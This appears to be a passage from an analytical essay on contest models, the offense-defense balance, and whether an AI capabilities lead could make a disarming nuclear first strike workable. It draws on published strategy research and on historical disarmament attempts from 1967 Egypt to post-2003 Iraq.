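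The choice of formula changes whether anyone fights at all. Under Tullock's formula, two rivals can't both stay unarmed, because the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. Under the difference formula, both can stay unarmed when the prize is not too large. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first puts in about 66 and the second puts in nothing, which leaves it about a 7 percent chance of winning. An opponent that doesn't much mind a rival's dominance may therefore allow it, but a government that expects to be destroyed will usually value the prize more than its attacker does.

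The difference formula implies that extra force helps most when the sides are nearly equal. Hirshleifer reports that T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German fighting in the Second World War found roughly that pattern, though the gain was greatest slightly off equality, which Dupuy attributed to the German army's better units. This is some evidence for the formula's shape in battles between similar armies, but not much evidence about contests between very unequal ones.

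None of these formulas has a term for intelligence, so in them it matters only to the extent that it becomes effort. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. A more capable side may also choose to fight less hard. One theme of *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a survey of the field, is that a side's share of power can fall as its productivity rises. This is probably because a productive country gives up more output when it moves workers into armies.

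### When both sides invest more

Contest formulas usually keep the same shape however large the two sides grow. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, equal growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

In their model of an invasion, an attacker might cross a border at any of N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his force D evenly across them. The attacker concentrates her force A at a few points, up to a maximum M at each, since crowded troops get in one another's way. To break through, she needs B times the defender's local force. The middle column of the table below shows the effects of an equal increase on both sides when N = 10, B = 2 and M = 1.

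Their second model concerns software flaws that the developers don't know about, which hackers call zero days. Attacker and defender search the same system independently, and the defender patches whatever he finds. If the system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one, the attacker can expect to hold

$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

flaws that the defender has missed, as long as neither effort exceeds N. The last column gives the results for ten flaws.

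| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have small forces, the defender has gaps that the attacker can exploit by surprise, but as both forces grow, the defender can eventually cover everything and surprise is worth nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the 1944 Normandy landings. The Allies ran a long deception campaign to make the Germans guard many possible landing places, then concentrated on five beaches. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans might have been able to hold every place they thought plausible. The Allies needed to be unpredictable even though they were the stronger side.

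The two models differ when one side is far superior. On the border, once the defender has five units, half a unit stands at every point. The attacker can bring at most one unit to each point, which is just too few to break through, so having more units doesn't help her. With software, a defender who finds nine of the ten flaws still leaves one, and an attacker who puts in enough effort will find it. If one flaw is enough, such an attacker is certain to succeed until the defender has found all ten.

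Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern: a fully defended point holds, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, the defense has gaps until then, and the attack fails overall if it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a ship, and the ship fires an equal number of interceptors. Each interceptor stops its target half the time, and every missile that gets past hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then give five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred give fifty. The defender can't fill the air with interceptors, because they would interfere with one another. Drone swarms might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

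They also argue that progress in AI and robotics often acts like extra investment, because it lets both sides find more software flaws or field more drones. If so, it could move a contest from the stage that favors attackers to the one that favors defenders. Both sides' tools may also find the same flaws, which would help the defender even earlier.

The main weakness of Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model is that all the investment goes into one round. They expect that adding more rounds would leave the basic pattern unchanged, but they haven't examined this in depth. Extra rounds would matter most at the border, where an attacker who can't break through in one assault may be able to wear the defender down in fifty, provided she can replace her losses and he can't.

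### Which contests keep the edge limited

The regress argument correctly implies that a stronger side can't win dominance just by predicting its opponent better. But its edge in the earlier contest may still be large, because it may win through better sensors, larger numbers or greater endurance.

The stronger side's edge stays limited when a single round decides the contest and the weaker side can hide its choice until it is too late to respond. It also stays limited when dominance requires a long chain of successes, or when the weaker side has covered every point an attack could use. The edge approaches certainty when the stronger side can see each move in time to answer it, or can survive losing many rounds while the weaker side can't escape.

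The same skill can therefore justify an attempt in one setting and rule it out in another. Suppose a side gets 0.75 by leaving its rival alone, 1 from dominance and 0 from failure, so it needs a chance of success above 75 percent. If it wins 55 percent of rounds, it shouldn't risk a single decisive clash. In a war of attrition with ten units each, its chance is 88 percent, so the attempt is worth making if the war does it little damage.

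The stronger side wants many small rounds, each too minor for its rival to stake everything on, while the weaker side wants to leave or to settle the matter in a single round. Trying to destroy all of an enemy's most dangerous weapons at once gives the weaker side that single round, because the weapons that survive can still do enormous damage.

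## Can a first strike disarm an opponent that hides its weapons?

A disarming first strike, which tries to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be fired, is the kind of option removal that military planners have studied most closely. A nuclear state deters attack mainly with its second strike, the retaliation it could still deliver with weapons that survived an attack. If a first strike destroyed those weapons too, the attacker would no longer have to guess whether the other side would dare to retaliate. But governments design their nuclear forces to survive such an attack, largely by hiding them.

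### What has to go right at once

The policy researcher Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements that an attacker would have to meet at the same time. Five are military. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, discuss another, which is to disable the enemy's command system. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.) Together these give the attacker six military tasks:

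- Destroy the silos, the hardened underground tubes that hold many of the largest missiles. The attacker usually knows where they are but needs almost a direct hit on each.
- Find and destroy the mobile launchers, large trucks that carry a missile and can leave their bases in a crisis.
- Find and destroy the submarines at sea, all within minutes of one another.
- Cut the command links that carry a launch order from the leaders to the crews.
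- Prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires as soon as it detects the attack. Missiles from another continent give it about thirty minutes, and missiles from a submarine about fifteen.
- Intercept whatever the defender still manages to fire.

Pimpale's remaining requirement is that leaders be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, planners expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions. Newer missiles are accurate enough to destroy their targets with much smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks this could cut the death toll to tens of thousands.

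The six tasks don't form a simple chain. A missile that survives harms the attacker only if its crew can launch it and its warhead gets past the defenses. If the defender has N warheads, the average number that arrive is

$$N \times s \times c \times g$$

where s is the share that survive, c the share of those that crews manage to launch, and g the share of those that get through. Good work at one stage can make up for poor work at another, and bringing any one of the three shares to zero would be enough. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the same three routes in an interview that she and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave to Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025.

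### Why 99 percent per target is not enough

Suppose an attacker relies on the first route alone and destroys each target with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all n targets is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 100 targets and 5 percent for 300. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a probability of 0.9999 for each.

If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and the warheads succeed or fail independently, every extra warhead sent at a target cuts the target's chance of surviving to a tenth of what it was.

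| Warheads per target | Chance of destroying one target | All of 25 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

Missile defense works like extra warheads. If the attacker destroys each of n single-warhead missiles with probability p and its defenses stop each survivor with probability d, nothing arrives with probability

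$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

Suppose a first strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, and missile defense has a 90 percent chance of intercepting each weapon that survives. The defense raises the chance that no weapon gets through from 5 percent to 74 percent. Pimpale therefore regards missile defense as the part that makes a first strike workable.

These figures assume that failures are independent, but many would be linked. The first warhead to explode at a silo can destroy or deflect the second, an effect planners call fratricide. A design fault in a fuse could disable every warhead that uses it. The defender might also detect the attack on radar and launch its missiles before the warheads land. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, the attacker's chance of destroying all the missiles in their silos can't exceed 95 percent, however many warheads it sends.

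Shared causes can also help the attacker. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has an even chance of finding each. If the searches are independent, it has about a one in a thousand chance of finding them all. But the searches may all rely on a new sensor that nobody knows will work, and that will find either every submarine or none. The attacker then has an even chance of finding all ten. The average number found is five in both cases. A technical breakthrough could therefore matter much more than the table suggests, and so could a new trick that fools every sensor of one kind.

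### What the models found

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived the subject after the Cold War with *The End of MAD?* (2006). They used a simple model of a nuclear exchange and concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm the long-range forces of Russia and China with a first strike. They thought only a surprise attack at peacetime alert levels had a reasonable chance of success, and that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a reply on a website about Russian nuclear forces, called primacy an elusive and poorly defined goal and pointed out that the claim meant destroying every Russian strategic launcher.

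Accuracy is the firmest part of their case. The chance that one submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article. Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 standing in 1985. The newer warheads would leave two, if they don't interfere with each other. Nuclear states had long protected their weapons by hardening or concealing them. Lieber argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy has undercut hardening and better sensors have undercut concealment.

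That argument is stronger on accuracy than on sensing. An attacker can measure a missile's accuracy on a test range, and the silo will stay where it is, but how well sensors find a truck or a submarine depends on what its crew does to avoid detection. According to a review of the 2017 article for H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, modern sensors can watch continuously and send their data at once, which puts both trucks and submarines at risk. But Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, concede that many countries could make their forces much more likely to survive, given enough time and motivation.

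Glaser and Fetter examined the Chinese case one weapon at a time. In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks.

They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that no silo missile would survive, and were virtually certain that no more than two would. If the outcome at each silo is independent of the others, this implies a success rate of about 97 to 99.7 percent per silo. At those rates, a strike on 300 silos would leave one to nine missiles on average.

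The trucks were a different matter. Twenty-five weapons would be enough if the attacker had located all 25 launchers and they stayed still. If the launchers were moving along known roads, it would take 100 to 300, because each warhead would cover only part of the road. Without their positions, no number that the United States could plausibly send would be enough. Glaser and Fetter judged that all 25 would probably survive in a crisis. If one in five failed to launch, 20 would be on their way. The United States had 44 interceptors, and if it fired two at each warhead, each with a 30 percent chance of a hit, the number arriving would be

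$$25 \times 0.8 \times 0.7^2 = 9.8$$

A higher estimate of the interceptors' quality, 55 percent, lowers this to four. Decoys or attacks on the radars that guide the interceptors would raise it back toward 20. China also had four missile submarines, but Glaser and Fetter counted them as highly vulnerable because they were about as noisy as Soviet boats from the 1970s and had to sail for almost two weeks to come within range of the continental United States.

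Their result rests on four assumptions: that China would put its forces on alert early in a crisis, could launch from unprepared sites, would follow best practices for avoiding detection, and could still send a launch order after an attack on its command system. If any of these is wrong, a strike would do much better. All four concern Chinese choices, so Glaser and Fetter concluded that China would decide the outcome of the competition. They cite RAND estimates for 2017 that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive if China was on low alert and 41 to 72 if it was on high alert.

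Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". This is bleaker for China than Glaser and Fetter's result, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Glaser and Fetter agree that the United States could until recently have destroyed most of China's long-range force, and the trucks that changed their answer mostly arrived after the years Wu modeled.

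These models also cover much smaller forces than the attacker would face today. The American think tank CNAS (2022) projected that China's stockpile would grow from 350 warheads in 2021 to between 620 and 1,250 by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more strategic weapons.

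### Decoys and the missing rehearsal

The debate over AI mainly concerns the hidden weapons. Fearon, whose chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues defended the coin-flipping general, doubts that AI could ever produce high confidence in a disarming strike, however capable it became. His first reason is that thousands of sensors, missiles, links and people would all have to work as intended, and automating the people's tasks would only add more hardware and software that could fail.

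His second reason comes from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that sensor fusion, which combines the reports of many sensors into one picture of what is where, may be too hard for any computer when the target is a well-run nuclear force. A computer can easily match the trucks in two satellite images, but nobody knows a method that is both fast and always right for three or more. This argument alone is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need a method that works in every case, and programs often do well on the cases that come up in practice.

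Missing information is a firmer limit. If a decoy has the same radar reflection, heat and radio traffic as a real launcher, no calculation can tell them apart. Suppose a country has 25 launchers and nine perfect decoys for each, making 250 vehicles. An attacker with 125 weapons can hit only half of them, and the chance that this half includes all 25 launchers is less than one in 30 million. But an attacker that can find and hit all 250 vehicles doesn't need to know which are real. The decoys then force it to hit ten times as many targets, but they don't save any launchers.

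Fearon's third reason is the lack of a full rehearsal, but an attacker can rehearse parts of the operation. It can follow submarines from port for years and count how often it loses one. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Following submarines this way can show that tracking is good, but showing that it is good enough is harder. An attacker needs about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a method works at least 99 percent of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it works at least 99.99 percent of the time. These trials would also test the method only against the defender's ordinary behavior, and a defender can save its best decoys and routes for a crisis.

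A first strike is even harder when weapons are hidden in places missing from the attacker's list. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy submarines can't follow. It could also leave weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small ones into the attacker's own country, where missile defenses couldn't stop them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that doesn't have to get past missile defenses. Smuggled weapons would be dangerous for their owner too, since their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent. But even suspecting that they exist makes the attacker less confident, as an unlisted hiding place did for the searcher.

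These arguments are weaker against an attacker that can afford to watch everything and strike everything it sees.

### The price of finding and the price of hiding

Pimpale's case for such an attacker is economic. It rests on what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the opponent's cost of neutralizing it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor needed to stop it costs 10 million, so the side building interceptors loses the race. If AI did most of the design, integration and paperwork, an interceptor might cost only 100,000 dollars. A rival without such AI would still pay 1 million per missile and could no longer protect itself by building more of them.

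Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to 1 million dollars, the same price as the missile.

Pimpale's own evidence also makes the tenfold cut look hard to achieve. At two rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration takes 21 or 22 percent, and making and launching the product takes the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale notes that production costs include a lot of engineering, and that some parts are expensive mainly because companies make so few. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is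 facing, can sell for over 100,000 dollars and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That is a good reason to expect large savings, but mass production would bring much of that saving to any buyer who ordered enough, with or without an AI lead.

Putting interceptors in orbit raises the attacker's costs again, because satellites circle the Earth and only a small fraction are over any one country at a given moment. Pimpale has in mind about 100,000 interceptors, which could shoot at missiles that the first strike missed. If one in a hundred is close enough, they offer 1,000 shots, and each extra missile that the defender could fire in the same salvo requires another 100 interceptors. At 100,000 dollars each, those cost 10 million dollars, so the attacker must again spend ten times as much as the defender.

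The economics of finding mobile launchers are much better for the attacker, because one surveillance network can monitor every launcher on the roads it covers. Glaser and Fetter estimate that covering China's deployment areas with radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness, would cost 100 billion dollars or more. At 100 billion, the cost per launcher is 4 billion dollars if China has 25 launchers, but only 100 million if it has 1,000. Adding launchers of the same kind therefore does little to restore the defender's position. Small camera satellites work only in daylight and clear weather, but Glaser and Fetter cite a price of about 100,000 dollars each, including launch, so a thousand would cost only 100 million dollars.

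AI would help here even without new satellites. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and that machine learning is well suited to searching them for known vehicles. Such an improvement would be invisible from outside, unlike a huge constellation of interceptors.

The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, digging tunnels, building decoys, moving under cloud or at night, and driving its launchers faster. American aircraft had no confirmed kills of mobile launchers in Iraq in 1991, although Chinese launchers are much larger and nuclear warheads don't have to land as close to destroy them. Jamming or shooting down satellites would open gaps in the attacker's surveillance, but it would be a dangerous escalation.

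Pimpale expects the attacker to win this exchange of moves because its stronger AI would let it adapt faster. According to the longer assessment, physical experiments limit that speed because they take time however clever the designer is. If experiments take up 30 percent of a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project runs only about three times as fast. Netting and tunnels need few experiments, so speed may matter less to the defender.

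The length of the lead matters even more. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build a disarming force after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. A defender seven months behind would get the same cheap engineering long before the attacker had finished building. Pimpale accepts that a smaller lead makes dominance harder, but suggests that self-improving AI systems could widen the lead. The argument therefore depends on a lead much longer than seven months or a much faster build-up.

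### Submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest weapons to find. According to Winter-Levy, this is because the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar and nearly every other electromagnetic signal, and modern boats are so quiet that submarines have collided without hearing each other. Listening devices have to pick out a submarine's faint sound in a noisy sea.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines with satellites. A moving submarine can leave a slight wake on the surface, and research has shown that radar satellites can detect it in certain conditions. A second set of satellites would use laser pulses, which at some frequencies can find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, a normal operating depth. But lasers need clear weather, and a submarine can reduce its wake by slowing down or diving deeper, so the satellites would find only some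 submarines some of the time.

An occasional sighting is of little use because it soon goes out of date. An hour after being sighted, a submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 300 square kilometers. After a day, the circle covers about 180,000 square kilometers, more than half the size of Italy. To strike every submarine at the same moment, the attacker has to keep tracking each one after finding it.

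Pimpale agrees, and says that only underwater drones could do this consistently. The drones would not have to search the whole ocean if satellites provided a starting location, or if they waited outside the ports. They would also have few boats to follow, since most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime. That makes trailing drones the most plausible threat to submarines in Pimpale's scheme, though a defender can look for drones near its own ports, jam them, or send out decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

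The attacker also needs to track all of the opponent's missile submarines. If it tracks each of five submarines with probability 0.9, independently, it tracks all five 59 percent of the time. At 0.99, it does so 95 percent of the time. Winter-Levy argues that missing even one would probably rule out any meaningful victory, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

A country with noisy submarines can also protect them by stationing them in defended waters near its coast. Glaser and Fetter describe a "bastion" strategy in which China would build missiles with a range of 10,000 to 12,000 kilometers and keep its submarines in the Yellow Sea or the Bohai Sea, where Chinese ships and aircraft could fend off American submarines and drones. The Chinese submarines would lose much of the advantage of hiding in a large ocean, but an attacker would have to fight its way in and would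 lose any surprise.

### What a 95 percent success leaves

In Pimpale's most favorable scenario for the attacker, the strike comes in peacetime without warning. Silos, bombers at their airfields, submarines in port and launchers in their garages are fixed targets, and only a few submarines at sea are hidden. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen to understand the attack and order a reply.

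Glaser and Fetter dismiss a surprise attack in peacetime as implausible and consider only strikes during a severe crisis or a war. Pimpale may be right that a peacetime attack is technically the easiest kind, but a defender can defeat it by always keeping some weapons away from their bases. Pimpale says that Russia keeps its mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, while Glaser and Fetter say that Russia's standard practice is to send some into the field. If Glaser and Fetter are right, Russia already has this protection and China could copy it, at some risk of accident or theft.

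Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that even a 95 percent effective first strike would bring dominance. If "95 percent effective" means that the strike destroys 95 percent of 600 warheads, 30 are left. Glaser and Fetter suggest that ten warheads on ten cities may do so much harm that more warheads would not make the outcome much worse. By that standard, 30 warheads could be almost as bad as 600. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history". Defenses would have to intercept at least 20 of the 30 warheads to leave no more than ten.

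If the figure instead means a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon, the strike is a gamble. By the rule for struggles over dominance, it is worth attempting when its chance of success is above (L − F)/(D − F). If leaving the rival alone (L) is worth 0, dominance (D) is worth 1, and retaliation is 20 times as bad as dominance is good, then failure (F) is worth −20 and the chance has to be above 95.2 percent. If retaliation is 100 times as bad, the chance has to be above 99 percent. The calculation is less clear in a war where the attacker expects a nuclear strike anyway, because leaving the rival alone is then no longer safe.

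The attacker also has to believe the estimated chance of success. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would accept this, let alone act on it. Suppose the system reports a 95 percent chance of success, but there is a 20 percent chance that its model is wrong, in which case the true chance is 50 percent. The overall chance of success is then 86 percent.

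Chinese strategy long relied on this doubt. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls it "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the other side must never feel confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed. The uncertainty has to be large enough to deter, but it doesn't require an assured second strike, which Wu says China lacked for decades.

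## What happened when stronger powers tried to disarm weaker ones?

No state has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal, so estimates of how such a strike would go rest on models. Conventional attempts to disarm an opponent are much more common, and historians can also trace what the opponent did over the following years, which the models mostly leave out.

Governments attack when they expect to succeed, so the famous attempts are not a random sample. Suppose a disarming strike would work in 50 crises out of 100, and advisers forecast each case correctly 80 percent of the time. If leaders attack only when the advisers approve, they attack 50 times and succeed 40 times. Their success rate is 80 percent, although a strike in a random crisis would work only half the time. The 50 strikes they decided against leave little trace, like those the United States considered while it alone had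 nuclear weapons.

Failed attempts at disarmament tend to be better known than successful ones, which biases the record in the other direction. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it, but people write far less about that raid than about the invasion of Iraq. The well-known cases are therefore good evidence of how disarmament can fail, but not of how often it does.

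### Egypt, 1967 to 1973

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's planners wanted to destroy the Egyptian air force, because without air cover the army in Sinai would have to fight in open desert under Israeli bombers. On June 5 nearly all of Israel's roughly 200 combat aircraft took off, leaving about a dozen to defend the country. They flew low over the Mediterranean in radio silence and arrived at 8:45 a.m. Egyptian time, when the dawn patrols had landed and many commanders were still driving to work. The pilots cratered the runways first, so nothing could take off, and then strafed the parked planes.

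By evening Egypt had lost about 300 of its roughly 420 combat aircraft. Few modern operations have come closer to turning a contest into a control problem. The airfields were fixed targets, Israeli intelligence had studied them for years, and the pilots had rehearsed on mock airfields in the desert. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a plane in under ten minutes, so the same aircraft attacked repeatedly. President Gamal Abdel Nasser accused the Americans and British of joining in. Israel held all of Sinai within four days.

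Egypt rebuilt its forces and fought back over the next six years. The Soviet Union replaced most of the lost aircraft, which Egypt now parked in concrete shelters. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with guided missiles, the first time any navy had sunk a warship with such weapons. In March 1969 Egypt began shelling the Israeli line along the Suez Canal, in what Nasser called a war of attrition. Israel tried to stop the shelling in January 1970 by bombing deep inside Egypt. The Soviet Union responded by sending thousands of its own soldiers to run antiaircraft missile batteries and fly fighters, so Israel now faced Soviet forces as well as Egyptian ones.

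In 1973 Egypt's air force still couldn't match Israel's, and Egyptian planners stopped trying to catch up. On October 6 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missile batteries, carrying guided anti-tank missiles. The Israelis had built a high sand rampart on their bank and expected breaching it to take a day or more. Egyptian engineers washed gaps through it with high-pressure water pumps in a few hours.

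On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel had a warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and its chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she feared losing American support. Her refusal is one of the few decisions against a disarming strike that historians can follow in detail.

Israel recovered and had the military advantage by the end of the war. Egypt lost many tanks on October 14, when they advanced beyond the cover of its missiles, and Israeli troops then crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. But Egypt regained all of Sinai through the peace treaty of 1979. Its government had treated the defeat of 1967 as temporary, which is how Clausewitz expected conquered states to see defeat.

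### The hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles, 1991

A coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991, to drive it out of Kuwait. One early aim was to remove Iraq's ability to fire Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, because an Israeli counterattack might have broken up a coalition that included Arab states. Aircraft bombed the fixed launch sites in western Iraq on the first night, but Iraq fired at Israel from trucks the next night.

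The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, counted about 1,500 strikes against Scud targets, of which only about 215 were aimed at mobile launchers. Many of the others hit factories, or bridges and culverts where launchers might hide. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches but could locate the launcher well enough to drop a weapon in only eight cases. Iraqi crews drove off within minutes of firing and left decoys behind. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The survey could not confirm any of these claims and judged that most of the objects destroyed were decoys or ordinary vehicles such as tanker trucks.

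Iraq fired about 88 missiles. One of them hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia three days before the war ended and killed 28 American soldiers. The launch rate fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards. The hunt for the launchers probably caused some of the drop by forcing crews to stay hidden, although Iraq may also have been saving missiles. Israel stayed out of the war, so the coalition got the political result it wanted without removing the launchers.

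After the war, the ceasefire terms required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who supervised the destruction of 48 missiles that had survived the bombing. Iraq hid some weapons from them and secretly destroyed others. Still, a few inspectors with a right of entry could find and count weapons that aircraft could not.

### The promise of better information

The ground war that followed the bombing lasted only 100 hours, and many American officers concluded that they were close to taking the uncertainty out of war. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1996, argued that a "system of systems" linking sensors, computers and precision weapons could let a commander see almost everything of military importance in an area 200 miles across. *Joint Vision 2010*, the American military's 1996 statement of how it would fight, made "information superiority" the basis of future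 operations.

Effects-based operations followed the same thinking. Planners started with the effect they wanted on the enemy and worked backward to the targets. The Air Force officers John Warden and David Deptula developed the idea while planning the 1991 air campaign. Warden described an enemy as a system of five rings, with leaders at the center and armed forces on the outside, and advised striking the center.

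Deptula's example was an underground command post for air defense. Destroying the bunker would have taken many bombs, but a few could put it out of action if the staff could no longer do their work or gave up trying. This saved aircraft for other targets. But although the plan treated the staff as components, its result depended partly on what they did.

US Joint Forces Command, which developed new methods for the American armed services, tested some of these ideas in 2002 in a war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander of a state in the Persian Gulf. The American side destroyed his communications network and expected him to switch to satellite and mobile phones, which it could monitor. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier instead. When the American fleet approached, he struck first, using cruise missiles and swarms of small boats,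 and sank 16 ships.

The organizers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do for the rest of the game. They said they had other things to test, which is a reasonable use of an expensive exercise. But the American victory that followed gave no evidence of how the methods would work against an opponent who could still choose freely.

### Iraq after 2003

The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove its weapons of mass destruction and Saddam Hussein's government. The government fell in three weeks, but the weapons turned out not to exist. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

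In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and security services, which put about 400,000 men with military training out of work. Large ammunition depots stood unguarded. Insurgents buried old artillery shells beside roads and set them off as vehicles passed, and these roadside bombs became the leading cause of American combat deaths. About 140 Americans had died by May 1, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations, and more than 4,000 died afterward.

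The invaders had planned for tanks, aircraft and chemical warheads, but the insurgents fought with an option that those plans had ranked low or left out. Before the invasion, American leaflets had urged Iraqi soldiers not to fight, and many had gone home expecting the new authorities to call them back. By disbanding the army, the invaders removed an option that suited their own interests, because these men could no longer join the winning side as soldiers.

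Violence in Iraq fell sharply from 2007, as the United States sent more troops and paid about 100,000 local fighters, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighborhoods. Researchers still disagree about how much each measure contributed. The payments worked by giving opponents a better option rather than by disarming them.

### Mattis against effects-based operations

In 2008 General James Mattis, who had commanded Marines in the invasion of Iraq and at Fallujah, ordered US Joint Forces Command, which he then led, to stop using effects-based operations in its training and doctrine. His argument in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* is close to the distinction between a game and a control problem. He accepted that effects-based methods help against "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure what an attack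 does. But he argued that they fail against people, whatever the technology or training, because "the enemy's free will", expressed through courage, imagination and resolve, "denies predictability in most aspects of war".

His main evidence was Israel's war against the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. Some Israeli officers believed that precision air attacks on critical systems could immobilize an enemy completely, with few or no ground troops. Israeli aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket launchers early in the war, but Hezbollah kept firing short-range rockets, which were small, numerous and easy to hide. It launched about 4,000 in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last day. Mattis called effects-based thinking an intellectual "Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

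Mattis also said that precision bombing alone had been ineffective in Iraq in 1991, in Kosovo in 1999 and in the opening phase of the 2003 invasion. Kosovo is a poor example because Serbia withdrew its forces after 78 days of bombing without a NATO ground invasion, though the threat of one and the loss of Russian support may have mattered as much as the bombs. NATO had expected this coercion to take a few days.

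Air power advocates replied that Mattis had criticized a distorted version of the concept. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that the original concept never required perfect intelligence and that the military had applied it badly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported a view among airmen that the approach could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq. General Tommy Franks had planned only for major combat, and asking what outcome the United States wanted would have forced planners to think about the aftermath.

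The airmen are right that planning should start from the outcome. Doing so would have shown the planners that they needed a plan for the occupation, but not what 400,000 dismissed Iraqis would do. Mattis is less convincing when he sorts targets into closed systems and people. Engineers repair a power grid and reroute its power, so an attack on it also gets a response, though a slower and more limited one.

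### Does killing the leaders work?

Researchers can statistically test Warden's advice to strike at the center, because governments have killed or captured the leaders of hundreds of armed groups. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group lost a leader. She found that groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that didn't. Older, larger and religious groups were especially hard to break this way.

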